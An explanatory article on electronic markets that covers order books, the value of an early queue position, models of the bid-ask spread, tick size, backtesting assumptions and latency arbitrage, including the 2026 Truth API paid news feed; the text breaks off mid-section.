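# Automated trading agents in electronic markets: speed, queues, arbitrage and price formation

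## How an electronic exchange turns orders into prices

Automated trading is the buying and selling of shares, bonds, futures and other financial assets by computer programs that choose and send orders without a person approving each one. Much of it happens on electronic exchanges, companies whose computers collect traders' orders, match buyers with sellers and publish the resulting prices. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at dealing desks still handled most trades. Markets in most major asset classes now run almost entirely on computers, according to *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021).

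Trading programs range from simple rules for splitting a large order into small pieces to systems that learn from their own results or use a large language model to read the news. They all send the same few kinds of message to the same kind of machine at an exchange. That machine's rules determine who trades, at what price and in what order. Economists call the study of such rules market microstructure.

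### Orders and the order book

A limit order specifies a security, a quantity, a side (buy or sell) and the worst price the trader will accept. If the exchange cannot fill the order at once, it keeps the order on a list, the limit order book, until another trader trades against it or its owner withdraws it. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately at whatever prices are available in the book. An immediate-or-cancel order has a limit price, but the exchange fills what it can on arrival and discards the rest instead of adding it to the book. A cancel is a request to remove an order from the book, and it works only if the order is still there when the request arrives.

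Most stock exchanges rank orders by price-time priority: the best price trades first, and at equal prices the earliest order trades first. Prices move in fixed steps called ticks, one cent for most US stocks. Suppose four traders have left these orders in the book for one stock:

| Arrival | Trader | Order |
|---|---|---|
| First | Chen | Sell 300 shares at 10.03 |
| Second | Ann | Sell 100 shares at 10.02 |
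| Third | Ben | Sell 200 shares at 10.02 |
| Fourth | Dora | Buy 400 shares at 10.00 |

The best buying price, or bid, is 10.00 and the best selling price, or ask, is 10.02. The two-cent gap is the bid-ask spread. To buy one share immediately, a trader pays 10.02, one cent above the midpoint of 10.01. This half-spread is the usual measure of the cost of an immediate trade. Ann, Ben, Chen and Dora are liquidity providers because their resting orders let others trade at once. A liquidity provider that quotes both a bid and an ask is a market maker.

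Four messages then arrive.

1. Eve sends a market order to buy 150 shares. Ann sells her 100 at 10.02 and Ben sells 50 at the same price. Chen's order is the oldest in the book but has a worse price, so Chen sells nothing.
2. Finn sends a limit order to buy 250 shares at 10.02. Ben's last 150 shares fill part of it. The other 100 go into the book as the new best bid, and the best ask is now Chen's 10.03.
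3. Gita sends an immediate-or-cancel order to sell 300 shares at 10.01 or better. She sells 100 to Finn at 10.02, because a trade takes the price of the resting order. Dora's bid of 10.00 is below Gita's limit, so the exchange cancels the remaining 200.
4. Finn has second thoughts and sends a cancel for the 100-share bid. Gita's order got there first, the bid no longer exists, and the exchange replies that the cancel came too late.

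The midpoint rose from 10.01 to 10.025 when Finn's bid entered the book, and fell to 10.015 after Gita's sale. The price came from the orders resting in the book at each moment, without anyone announcing it. Ben could sell only after Ann had finished selling, and a place nearer the front of such a queue is worth money.

### From the trader's computer to the public feed

An order passes through several machines before it can trade. Aquilina and colleagues, who worked with message records from the London Stock Exchange, describe the usual arrangement. The message passes the exchange's firewall and reaches a gateway, a computer that verifies it, runs risk checks and translates it into the central system's format. Many gateways work in parallel, and a sequencer merges their messages into one line for each security. The matching engine, the computer that holds the order book, then applies the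 rules to each message in turn. Private confirmations return through the gateways to the traders concerned, while a separate processor sends any change in the book to everyone who subscribes to the public data feed.

Deutsche Börse, which runs the Eurex derivatives exchange and the Xetra stock market in Frankfurt, publishes unusually detailed timings for its own version of this path. Its *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives a median time of about 12 microseconds (millionths of a second) for a message to travel from the gateway's network card to the matching engine, which assigns priority when it reads the message in. The public feed goes out before the private replies. For Eurex futures, the median lead is 7.5 microseconds when a trade occurs, so a firm can learn from the public feed that its own resting order has traded before its confirmation arrives. Deutsche Börse recommends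 that firms needing the fastest information use the public feed first and confirm afterwards.

The matching engine processes messages in a single line, which is what matters for the economics of speed. Each message changes the order book for the next one, so the engine has to finish one before it starts another. If two traders both want Ann's 100 shares, only one gets them, because the rules don't allow ties. Aquilina and colleagues note that even if a million messages for one security arrived at exactly the same moment, the engine would have to process them one by one. So when two firms with identical equipment see the same news at the same instant, one will still be first, if only because of tiny random differences in how long a gateway takes.

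Trading floors had time priority too, but computers can distinguish messages that arrive much closer together than two shouts a thousandth of a second apart, which a person cannot tell apart. Deutsche Börse found that when two messages entered the same network switch more than three nanoseconds (billionths of a second) apart, the later one never overtook the earlier. The queue grows during bursts of activity because the gateways can take in about 8,000 messages per millisecond, while the engine typically starts matching about 300 in that time. The 300th message in a burst therefore waits roughly a millisecond behind the first, and its sender can do nothing to a resting order in the meantime.

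### Why there is a spread

A dealer who stands ready to buy at 10.00 and sell at 10.02 appears to earn two cents on each share bought and resold. Part of this spread covers the expense of processing trades and the risk of holding unwanted shares. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, modelled a dealer who has no expenses, does not mind risk and faces enough competition to earn nothing on average. Even this dealer has to quote two different prices, because some customers know more than the dealer does.

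The dealer cannot see whether the next customer is informed, but can learn something about the share's value from whether that customer buys or sells. The dealer therefore sets the ask at the expected value of the share if the next customer buys, and the bid at its expected value if the next customer sells.

The following example uses the version of the model restated in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022), in which a fixed fraction of traders is informed. A share is equally likely to turn out to be worth 101 or 99, so its expected value is 100. Of every 100 customers, 20 know the true value, and they buy if it is 101 and sell if it is 99. The other 80 trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and are equally likely to buy or sell.

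If the true value is 101, the chance that the next customer buys is 20% (the informed) plus half of 80% (the rest), or 60%. If the true value is 99, only the uninformed buy, and the chance is 40%. Since the two values were equally likely beforehand, a purchase raises the probability of 101 to 60%. The calculation for the ask is then

ask = 0.60 × 101 + 0.40 × 99 = 100.20

and the same steps for a sale give a bid of 99.80.

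At these prices the dealer breaks even. One buyer in five is informed and pays 100.20 for something worth 101, so the dealer loses 0.80. The other four pay 100.20 for something worth 100 on average, so the dealer gains 0.20 from each. The loss to better-informed traders is called adverse selection, and uninformed customers pay for it through the spread. The spread widens as the informed share grows. If half the traders were informed, the quotes would be 100.50 and 99.50.

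The trades also carry the hidden information into the price, a process economists call price discovery. After one purchase the dealer believes 101 has a 60% chance, and repeating the calculation from there gives a new ask of about 100.38 and a new bid of 100.00. Further purchases push the quotes closer to 101. A run of buyers who just happened to want shares would have the same effect, so any single change in the quotes may be a mistake. But Glosten and Milgrom proved that the dealer's estimate and the insiders' converge as trades accumulate, provided that buying and selling stay reasonably balanced.

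The market can also break down. If there are too many informed traders, and other customers stay away when the spread widens, the dealer can't break even at any pair of quotes and trading stops. Informed traders then can't reveal what they know by trading, so the market stays closed until the information gets out some other way. The market in the example never closes because its 80 customers trade at any price, which real customers may not do.

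Glosten and Milgrom's dealer handles one share at a time. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, studied how much an informed trader should buy. In Kyle's model a single insider knows what the asset is worth, "noise traders" buy and sell random amounts, and market makers see only the total of the two. They move the price in proportion to that total, by an amount per share that economists call lambda. This is the standard model of price impact, the movement of a price in the direction of a trade. In the one-round version, lambda is half the uncertainty about the asset's value divided by the typical size of noise trading. If that uncertainty is one dollar and noise trading is typically 10,000 shares (both as standard deviations), net buying of 10,000 shares raises the price by 50 cents. The insider therefore trades less aggressively, disguises the trades among the noise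 traders' orders and reveals the information gradually. Twice as much noise trading lets the insider trade and earn twice as much, without making prices more volatile.

### High-frequency traders and the equipment they buy

On today's exchanges the dealer in these models is usually a program. High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading that holds positions only briefly and depends on very low latency. Latency is the time between an event and the trader's response reaching the exchange. Aldridge (2026) writes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that HFT firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s. HFT firms also take other traders' quotes, and many do both. They profit by making small gains very often. In 2014 the chief executive of Virtu, an HFT firm, indicated that only 51 to 52% of its trades made money.

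These firms spend heavily to reduce delay at each stage. They rent space for their computers in the same data centre as the exchange's machines, which is called co-location. Exchanges try to give co-located firms equally fast connections, and Deutsche Börse keeps its connecting cables within 35 centimetres of one another in length, a difference of 1.75 nanoseconds. Firms also buy data streams straight from each exchange, known as direct feeds. Between cities, they send data over microwave links because radio signals travel faster through air than light does through glass fibre. Inside the data centre, they build trading rules into specialised chips, which respond faster than software on an ordinary processor.

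The fastest participants' response times are close to the physical limit of the exchange's own network. At Eurex, the exchange's equipment alone takes at least 2,787 nanoseconds between sending a public data message and receiving any response. In the most active products, about ten participants respond within 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own machines account for at most about 43 of them. According to Deutsche Börse, the fastest can begin sending a reply when the first bit of an incoming message arrives, while still reading the rest. If the message turns out to be of no interest, they change the address on the outgoing reply so that the network discards it.

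### One share, many exchanges

In the United States, a share trades in many order books at once, rather than the single book described so far. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, counted 17 operating stock exchanges in its *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), up from eight in 2005. The Texas Stock Exchange has since joined them, with $275 million from investors, according to Venable's *Texas Stock Exchange Opens for Trading* (2026). Since the end of 2024, more than half of US share volume has regularly traded outside exchanges, on private systems and with dealers who fill orders themselves.

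Each exchange has its own matching engine and its own queue. Suppose two exchanges show a bid of 10.00 and an ask of 10.02. A large buyer takes all the offers at 10.02 on the first, and other buyers raise the bid there to 10.04. Until the sellers on the second exchange react, anyone can buy there at 10.02 and sell on the first at 10.04. The remaining offer at 10.02 is now a stale quote, meaning that its price no longer reflects public information. Taking a stale quote before its owner can cancel it is called sniping.

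The US trade-through rule requires trading venues to have procedures that prevent trades at a worse price than the best quote displayed on another exchange, with some exceptions. It doesn't set time priority across exchanges, so an earlier order on one exchange has no priority over a later order at the same price on another. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule, partly because it may have helped so many exchanges survive and thereby created opportunities for fast traders. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reported in October that changes could come in early 2027.

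The prices a trader sees depend on the data feed. A consolidated feed gathers quotes from all the US exchanges, but it is slower than direct feeds because the exchanges' data centres are in different places and their quotes take time to reach the point where the feed is put together. The consolidated feed sometimes shows a bid on one exchange above the ask on another, which looks like a free profit, but the SEC concludes that most of these cases are stale information. Faster traders have usually taken any real opportunity before it appears on the consolidated feed.

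Price gaps also open between different securities that move together. When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, funds that track the same index of large US companies become mispriced elsewhere.

### Private information and public information seen sooner

The insider in Kyle's model and the firm that reads the Chicago price first both profit at a liquidity provider's expense. In both cases the provider sells just before the price rises, but for different reasons. A faster computer would not help the provider against the insider, because the provider does not know that its quote is wrong. The insider's trade brings information into the price that might not have reached it for days. After a jump in Chicago, the provider may know that its quote is wrong and may already have sent a cancel, but it loses because the exchange processes another message first. The Chicago price was already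 public, and the quote was about to change anyway.

Budish, Cramton and Shim made this distinction in 2015, and Aquilina and colleagues build on it. They reserve the term latency arbitrage for opportunities so mechanical and obvious that capturing them is mainly a contest of speed. The boundary is less clear in practice than in the definition. Glosten and Milgrom allowed that their informed traders might be people who are especially good at processing public information. An analyst who notices what others have missed in a published earnings report therefore counts as informed in the models, just as an insider does. A program that buys because the headline profit figure exceeds the forecast is competing on speed, since every competing program can make the same comparison.

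## Why an early place in the queue is worth money

Suppose a stock has a bid of 10.01 and an ask of 10.02, and Hana sends a limit order to sell 100 shares at 10.02. Other sellers already offer 900 shares at that price, so price-time priority puts her behind them. The number of shares still ahead of hers when the price next moves largely determines whether she sells and whether the sale turns out well for her.

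### How an order moves up

| Event | Shares ahead of Hana | Shares behind her |
|---|---|---|
| Hana joins the queue | 900 | 0 |
| A buyer takes 300 shares | 600 | 0 |
| Sellers ahead of her cancel 200 | 400 | 0 |
| New sellers offer 1,000 shares at 10.02 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Sellers behind her cancel 300 | 400 | 700 |

Trades take shares from the front of the queue, so every purchase moves Hana up. A cancellation moves her up only if the cancelled order was ahead of hers. New orders at the same price leave her absolute position unchanged but improve her relative position. *Dynamics of Order Positions and Related Queues in a Limit Order Book* (2015) models the two positions separately.

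An order in a long queue moves forward mainly because orders ahead of it are cancelled. Moallemi and Yuan (2016), in *A Model for Queue Position Valuation in a Limit Order Book*, rebuilt Nasdaq's order book for Bank of America shares in August 2013. On 9 August, the average queue was about 50,000 shares and the average trade was about 2,800, and there were fewer than two trades a minute that left the price unchanged. Trades alone would have taken at least 11 minutes to clear the queue, but the price changed about every minute and a half. There were also about 122 cancellations a minute, more than 70 for each trade.

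Hana's wait can end in four ways.

- A buyer takes 500 shares or more, and other sellers remain at 10.02. Hana has sold for half a cent more than the midpoint of 10.015.
- Buyers take every share at 10.02 and new bids arrive at that price. Hana has sold at 10.02, but the midpoint is now 10.025, so she would have done better to wait.
- The buyers at 10.01 run out and sellers start offering shares there. Hana's order is still in the book, but nobody will pay 10.02 while shares are available for less.
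- Hana cancels.

In the third case she can move her offer down to 10.01, but it then joins the back of the queue at that price. On most exchanges, increasing an order's size also sends it to the back of the queue, or at least sends the added shares there. Otherwise a trader could hold an early place with a single share and enlarge the order when a buyer appeared. An order usually keeps its place when the trader reduces its size.

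A new price level starts with an almost empty queue, so the best time to get an early place is just after the price changes. Moallemi and Yuan describe the race that follows when a trade fills every order at the current ask. Many firms want to be first at the next price up, and a slightly faster firm can end up far ahead in the queue.

### What the place is worth

For an order resting at the best price, Moallemi and Yuan write the value as

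order value = fill probability × (half-spread − expected adverse move given a fill)

The half-spread is what the trader gains compared with trading at the midpoint. The adverse move is how far the share's value has moved against the trader by the time the order fills. An order that doesn't fill produces no gain or loss.

Two identical orders at the same price can have values of opposite sign because of their places in the queue. In this invented example, the stock's spread is one tick, so a filled order earns the half-spread of 0.5 tick minus any later price move against it. If an order at the front fills 70% of the time and the price then moves against it by an average of 0.3 tick, its value is 0.7 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.14 tick. If an order at the back fills 30% of the time and the average move against it is 0.7 tick, its value is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.7), or −0.06 tick. With a one-cent tick, the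 difference of 0.2 tick is worth $2 on 1,000 shares.

The adverse move is larger at the back of the queue. The next buyer, however small, trades with the front order, but only a large purchase reaches the last one, and large purchases come more often from informed traders. A purchase that takes the last share also uses up the whole price level. For both reasons, the seller at the back tends to sell just before the price rises. When the price is about to fall and the seller would benefit from selling at 10.02, buyers usually don't get that far down the queue.

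Moallemi and Yuan trace this argument to Lawrence Glosten, who also concluded in 1994 that if prices move in steps, sellers keep joining the queue until the last order is worth nothing. A long queue is therefore a sign that the places near its front are valuable.

An early place offers less protection if no other orders are behind it. *The Market Maker's Dilemma* (2025), which uses data from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, relates the price move against a filled order to the volume left in the queue when it fills. The first order in a long queue leaves plenty of volume behind it, so the price can stay where it is, whereas the only order at a price leaves none. A long queue on the other side of the book adds to the risk, because the price is more likely to rise if many buyers are waiting when Hana's sell order fills. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) describes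 the same trade-off for a program that posts orders early in thin queues. The program gains priority but is exposed if the other orders disappear before a large trade arrives.

Traders don't know exactly what place in the queue an order will get when they send it, because other orders are on the way at the same time. When a share trades on several exchanges, they may not know the order's place even after it arrives. *Queuing Uncertainty of Limit Orders* gives the example of two exchanges that each hold one order at the best ask. Both orders are first in their own queue, but the next buyer may go to either exchange, and the seller on the other exchange is then effectively second.

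The queue also makes it harder for market makers to sell shares they don't want. A market maker who has just bought too many may be stuck behind competitors who are in no hurry to sell. *Queuing and inventories in limit order markets* finds evidence in futures data that market makers do a poor job of spreading the risk of unwanted inventory among themselves. But rearranging the queue to spread this risk best would reduce the quantity on offer by up to 8.4%.

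### Calculating the chance of a fill

*A Stochastic Model for Order Book Dynamics* (Cont, Stoikov and Talreja, 2010) treats the order book as a set of queues, one at each price. Limit orders, market orders and cancellations arrive at random, each at its own average rate, and the probability of each next event depends only on the current state of the book. The model uses these rates to calculate the probability that an order trades before the price changes.

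A much simpler version with one queue shows the method. Suppose all orders are the same size. Buyers arrive three times a minute on average, each seller ahead of Hana cancels once a minute on average, and once a minute on average the price falls and leaves the queue behind. If Hana is first, a buyer comes before the price change with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If one seller is ahead of her, four events a minute would move her up and one would leave her behind. She reaches the front with probability 4/5 and then sells with probability 75%, which makes 60%. The same steps give the rest:

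| Orders ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of selling | 75% | 60% | 50% | 37.5% | 30% |

Each additional place costs less than the one before, partly because a longer queue has more people in it who may cancel.

Newer work estimates these chances with fewer assumptions about how orders arrive. *KANFormer for Predicting Fill Probabilities via Survival Analysis in Limit Order Books* (2025) uses a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive when some leave the study early. The model estimates how long orders take to fill when some are cancelled first, and queue position is one of its inputs. *Optimal Order Placement under a State-Dependent Hawkes Process Limit Order Book model* (2026) estimates the chance of a complete fill for a 205-share order at different prices. The chance falls with distance from the midpoint and rises with the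 number of market orders that arrive. For a sell order at the best ask, it is practically 100% when more than ten market orders arrive within the interval studied.

The fill probability is only half of the value formula. Moallemi and Yuan criticize earlier queueing models because trades in them carry no information, so a fill at the back is as good as a fill at the front. In their model, the share's value changes in two ways. Every trade moves it in proportion to the trade's size, as in Kyle's model, and news occasionally makes it jump. An upward jump fills every sell order at the best ask, and the sellers receive less than the new value. After a downward jump, the sellers cancel. Cancellations shrink the queue by a random percentage, spread evenly along its length.

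An order's current value is the average of its values after each possible next event, weighted by how likely that event is. Moallemi and Yuan solved the resulting equations numerically. Part of the value comes from the next trade, which may fill the order on good or bad terms. The rest comes from the chance to move up the queue before later trades, and a calculation that covers only the next trade omits it.

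For Bank of America stock, a place at the very front of the queue was worth an estimated 0.26 tick more than a place behind an average queue on 9 August 2013, and 0.21 tick more on 20 August. There were more price changes per trade on 20 August (0.69 against 0.43), which left orders less time to move up the queue.

They also tested the model by replaying historical data for nine heavily traded US shares and funds whose spread was nearly always one tick. Each day they inserted 1,000 imaginary orders at random times, some at the back of the queue and some at the front. They valued each fill by comparing its price with the midpoint one minute later, and averaged the results over 30 trading days. All values in the table are in ticks.

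| Security | Fill probability at the back | Adverse move at the back | Value at the back | Value at the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 60% | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Cisco | 59% | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| General Electric | 60% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Ford | 64% | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Intel | 61% | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Pfizer | 58% | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Petrobras | 53% | 0.89 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
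| Emerging markets fund (EEM) | 63% | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Developed markets fund (EFA) | 53% | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

A place at the front of the queue was worth 0.05 to 0.17 tick more than one at the back in every case, and the model's predictions were mostly close to these results. Orders at the back filled far more often than in the invented example, but many of them filled when the price moved through their level. In the model without cancellations, an order at the end of an infinitely long queue still fills whenever the next price jump goes against it.

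The values include a rebate of 0.3 tick, which Nasdaq paid to the owner of a resting order when the order traded. Without the rebate, the back order would have lost money in all nine securities, because the adverse move was larger than the half-spread of 0.5 tick in each. The rebate has less effect on the difference in value between the front and back orders, because both receive it when they trade.

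These estimates are more than a decade old and come from stocks chosen because their queues are long. *From Glosten-Milgrom to the whole limit order book* (2019), which uses a different model and stocks priced in euros, also finds queue values of the same order of magnitude as the spread.

### When the tick is too coarse

Hana might be willing to sell at 10.015 to get ahead of everyone offering at 10.02. But the exchange doesn't accept offers at 10.015, and an offer at 10.01 would give up the whole spread. When the tick is large compared with the spread that competition would produce, sellers can't compete by offering a better price, so they compete to arrive first.

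Yao and Ye (2018), in *Why Trading Speed Matters*, compare the one-tick minimum spread to a legal minimum price. A legal minimum price attracts more sellers than buyers, so something other than price has to decide who gets to sell. With a one-tick minimum spread, time priority decides, and the fastest firms get the extra profit. One cent is 0.2% of the price of a $5 share but only 0.01% of a $100 share, so the effect should be strongest in low-priced stocks. Yao and Ye found that HFT firms supplied a larger fraction of liquidity where the tick was larger relative to the price, and that the larger relative tick made trading more costly overall.

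An earlier version of their study, *Price Constraints, Speed Competition, and Liquidity*, sorted stocks by company size and share price. Among large companies, HFT firms provided 49.60% of liquidity in the low-priced stocks and 27.54% in the high-priced ones. Sorting by size rules out company size as the explanation for this gap, but low-priced and high-priced stocks may differ in other ways.

*Who provides liquidity, and when?* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2021) works out the theory in a model market with equally fast HFT firms and two kinds of investor. Some investors always trade at the quoted price. Others, such as pension funds and similar institutions, use execution algorithms, which are programs for buying or selling cheaply. These are slower than HFT programs but can also post limit orders.

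A small example shows the effect of the tick in their model. Suppose that of every ten events that remove a resting sell order, nine are ordinary purchases and one is good news that raises the share's value by 3 cents. If an HFT firm could quote any price, it would break even by selling 0.3 cents above the share's value, because it would earn 0.3 cents nine times and lose 2.7 cents once. With a one-cent tick and the value midway between two allowed prices, the lowest price above the value is 0.5 cents away. At that price, the firm earns 4.5 cents on the nine purchases and loses 2.5 cents on the news, a profit of 2 cents over ten events. All the HFT firms want this profit, so they race to refill the queue each time somebody takes the order at its front. The execution algorithms can't win the race or offer a price in between, so they pay the spread.

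With a half-cent tick, the lowest price above the value would be 0.25 cents away, and HFT firms would lose money by quoting there. They would have to quote wider, so execution algorithms could post better prices. An execution algorithm can afford to do this because it has to trade anyway and would otherwise pay the full spread.

Li and colleagues proved that in their model any tick above zero makes trading more expensive on average for investors than no tick. For each tick size they compared, they drew 100,000 random combinations of how often news arrives and what share of investors use algorithms. Average costs rose with the tick size, both for investors who used algorithms and for those who didn't. These were hypothetical markets, and the main version of the model allows only one share at each price, so the size of the increase is of little use for estimating costs in any real stock.

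Evidence from currency trading complicates the case for smaller ticks. *What Makes HFTs Tick?* studies a foreign exchange market that reduced its tick and later increased it. The main effect of the reduction was that HFT firms traded against other traders' quotes much more often. Prices changed more frequently and in smaller steps, and fast firms profited from these signals, often at the expense of slower traders. A smaller tick can therefore shift rewards from traders who queue first to those who react first.

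In the United States, the SEC adopted a half-cent tick in September 2024 for stocks with narrow spreads. Davis Polk's *Reg NMS resized* gives the SEC's estimate that the change would cover almost 1,800 stocks, with 66% of share volume but 43% of dollar volume, so their shares are cheaper than average, as Yao and Ye's argument would suggest. In June 2026 the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) postponed the change by a year, to November 2027, because firms were already busy with other required changes to their systems. The rule may change before then, as Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reports that the SEC intends to rewrite it again.

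The same order postponed a lower cap, of 0.1 cents per share for most stocks, on the fees that exchanges charge for trading against a displayed quote. Exchanges use these fees to pay rebates. Moallemi and Yuan's figures suggest that a large cut in rebates would discourage traders from joining the back of a long queue.

### Sharing trades in proportion to size

Some futures markets use pro-rata allocation, which divides each trade among all orders at the best price in proportion to their size. Suppose three sellers offer 100, 300 and 600 contracts at the same price, in that order of arrival, and a buyer takes 200. Under time priority, the first two sell 100 each and the third sells nothing. Under pro-rata allocation, they sell 20, 60 and 120. Arriving earlier at an existing price then has no value, so traders have no reason to race to join the queue.

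But the first seller, who wants to sell 100 shares, has a reason to offer 1,000, because her share of the 200 would rise from 20 to about 105. She risks selling ten times what she intended if somebody buys everything on offer. If all three sellers multiply their orders by ten, they are back at 20, 60 and 120, and the book displays 10,000 shares although they want to sell only 1,000.

The survey *Limit Order Books* (2010) describes choosing an order size as a substantial difficulty for traders in markets with pro-rata allocation. This allocation encourages large orders, which can make more shares available to buyers. Time priority encourages traders to post orders early, and without it they have little reason to show what they want to trade before they have to.

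### Backtests that start at the front

Traders backtest a strategy by running it on historical data. If the strategy uses limit orders, the backtest needs a rule for when an imaginary order would have traded. The easiest rule is to fill the order as soon as any trade takes place at its price, but this puts the order at the front of every queue.

In the invented example above, 1,000 orders of 100 shares at the back of the queue lose $60 with a one-cent tick. A backtest that treats them as front orders shows a profit of $140. It counts too many fills, and the extra fills are mostly profitable because they come from small purchases that would never have reached the back. In Moallemi and Yuan's replay, which used real data, assuming a front place would have more than doubled the value of a Bank of America order, from 0.14 to 0.31 tick. For Petrobras, it would have turned a loss of 0.04 tick into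 a gain of 0.03.

Their replay avoided this by filling an imaginary order at the back of the queue only when a real order that had arrived later at the same price also traded. This check requires data on every order. Data that give only the total quantity at each price don't show whether a cancelled order was ahead of the imaginary one or behind it, so the tester has to guess. Even detailed data can't show how other traders would have reacted to the imaginary order. Moallemi and Yuan assumed that their imaginary orders were too small to matter, which is less plausible for a strategy that trades large quantities.

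Published tests of AI trading agents often omit the details a reader would need to check what was assumed about an agent's place in the queue. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of agents whose decisions researchers had tested in historical, simulated or live markets. Only 47 reported how the agents' orders were executed, and 47 reported trading costs. For an agent meant to earn the spread with limit orders, the assumption about its place in the queue can determine whether the test shows a profit. The omission matters little for an agent that buys a few shares at the asking price and holds them for a month.

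## How latency arbitrage works and why competition does not remove it

Even the first order in a queue loses money if the price jumps and somebody trades against it before its owner can cancel it. S&P 500 futures trade in Chicago, while funds that hold the same stocks trade on exchanges whose computers are in New Jersey. When the price of either the futures or the funds jumps, the other price has to follow.

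### One jump in Chicago

Suppose the index stands near 5,000 and a fund share is worth a tenth of that. Mara runs a market-making program that bids 500.00 and asks 500.01 for 1,000 shares, so the midpoint is 500.005. Four other fast firms watch the same prices.

1. In Chicago, a large buyer pushes the futures up by half an index point. A fund share is now worth five cents more, and its midpoint should be 500.055.
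2. The new futures price reaches New Jersey by microwave about four milliseconds later. All five firms rent such links and receive it at practically the same moment.
3. Mara's program sends a cancel for her offer at 500.01, followed by new quotes five cents higher.
4. Each of the four rivals sends an immediate-or-cancel order to buy 1,000 shares at 500.01.
5. The exchange's sequencer puts the five messages in a line, and a rival's order happens to come first. It buys 1,000 shares for 4.5 cents less than the new midpoint, a gain of $45. The rival can sell two futures contracts at the new price, so that a later fall in the index does no harm. The other three orders find nothing at 500.01 and expire, and the exchange tells Mara that her cancel came too late.

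Mara was no slower than her rivals, but to save her quote she had to arrive before all four of them. With identical equipment and a random order of arrival, she would lose four times out of five. A minute later, a price jump may leave somebody else's quote out of date, and Mara's program will be among the snipers. Aquilina and colleagues found about one such race a minute in each share of the FTSE 100, the index of large British companies.

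Traders were sniping stale quotes before they used microwave links. Foucault, Kozhan and Tham (2017), in *Toxic Arbitrage*, recall the "SOES bandits" of the 1990s, day traders who used Nasdaq's Small Order Execution System to trade against dealers slow to update their quotes. The system automatically executed small orders at the dealer's posted price, so a dealer who had missed the news could not refuse the trade.

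### Where stale quotes come from

Related assets are those whose prices must keep a fixed relation to each other. Examples are futures and funds, two classes of share in one company, a share listed in two countries, and three currencies that traders can exchange in a circle. News usually moves the price of one asset in the group first, and the quotes for the others are stale until the traders who posted them react.

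The same problem arises when a single asset trades on several exchanges, as in the earlier example of offers left behind at 10.02 on a second exchange. A market maker who quotes one share on ten exchanges has ten quotes to cancel after the price jumps, and faces a separate race on each exchange.

Dark pools are private trading venues that don't display the orders waiting in them. Many take their prices from a public exchange, often using the midpoint between its bid and ask. Suppose the exchange's bid and ask rise from 10.00 and 10.02 to 10.04 and 10.06, but a dark pool still uses the old midpoint of 10.01. A fast firm can buy in the pool at 10.01 and sell on the exchange at 10.04. The seller in the pool may have asked for the current midpoint but received an old one. Foley and Ruf, in an article for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, trace the delay to the time a pool needs to calculate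 prices and the time the data take to travel from the exchange.

*Sharks in the dark* (2023), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses records from several dark pools that show which firm placed each order. It conservatively estimates that at least 4% of dark trading takes place at stale prices. HFT firms were on the profitable side of those trades 96 to 99% of the time. They almost never provided liquidity in the pools, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

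### Paying to see the news first

A piece of text can also make a quote stale. News providers have long charged traders for early access to market-moving reports, and financial firms pay for fast connections to social networks. Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, mentions X and Reddit in a letter objecting to a newer product of this kind.

Trump Media & Technology Group announced the product, Truth API, on 16 July 2026. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program get data from another. Trump Media owns the social network Truth Social, where President Trump often announces policy. Reuters reported that the company promised "the fastest" access to posts from the highest-ranking accounts and aimed the product at businesses that suffer most from delayed information, such as algorithmic trading firms. The posts can be worth a lot to such firms.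 In April, stocks gained $1.5 trillion after Trump posted that he would pause planned strikes on Iranian infrastructure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Nearly a dozen firms are already paying up to $100,000 per month*).

The feed started on 1 August with ten accounts. By 10 August it had more than ten customers, mostly HFT firms, who paid between $60,000 and $100,000 a month. The defendants in a lawsuit over the service put its speed advantage at about 50 milliseconds (Gibbs, 2026, *Trump ordered to reveal who is paying up to $100k*). A person reading the post would not notice that difference, but it is about 4,000 times the 12 microseconds that a message typically takes from the gateway to the matching engine at Deutsche Börse, so better chips and shorter cables can't make up for it.

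For those 50 milliseconds, the post is private information held by paying subscribers. A market maker without the feed is like Glosten and Milgrom's dealer, who cannot tell whether the next buyer has seen something. Subscribing puts it in Mara's position, with a chance to cancel its quotes, so firms have a reason to subscribe even if they never snipe. Joe Saluzzi, co-founder of the brokerage Themis Trading, told Fortune (2026) that big firms would need the service, and estimated that about 100 HFT firms might be willing to pay. At the August prices, 100 subscribers would spend a total of $72 million to $120 million a year without gaining a speed advantage over each other.

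Whether the service is legal is in dispute. Rogelberg quotes an economist who calls it insider trading, and also reports the company's reply that the posts are publicly available data, which many businesses license in the same way. Two press organisations, The Intercept and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, have sued Trump and White House officials, arguing that paid priority for official statements violates the constitution. On 24 November a federal judge allowed them to gather some evidence from Trump Media about how the service works. Their request for an injunction is pending, and Truth API continues to operate.

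### A model in which nobody has secrets

In most businesses, a profit that any well-equipped firm can earn attracts rivals until it disappears. Budish, Cramton and Shim, in their 2015 paper *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, explain why rivals don't remove this one. Their model leaves out the usual reasons for a spread:

- One security is always worth exactly what a public signal indicates, as if the fund followed the futures perfectly. The signal stays constant for a random time and then jumps, up or down with equal probability.
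- All trading firms see the signal at once, and nobody has private information.
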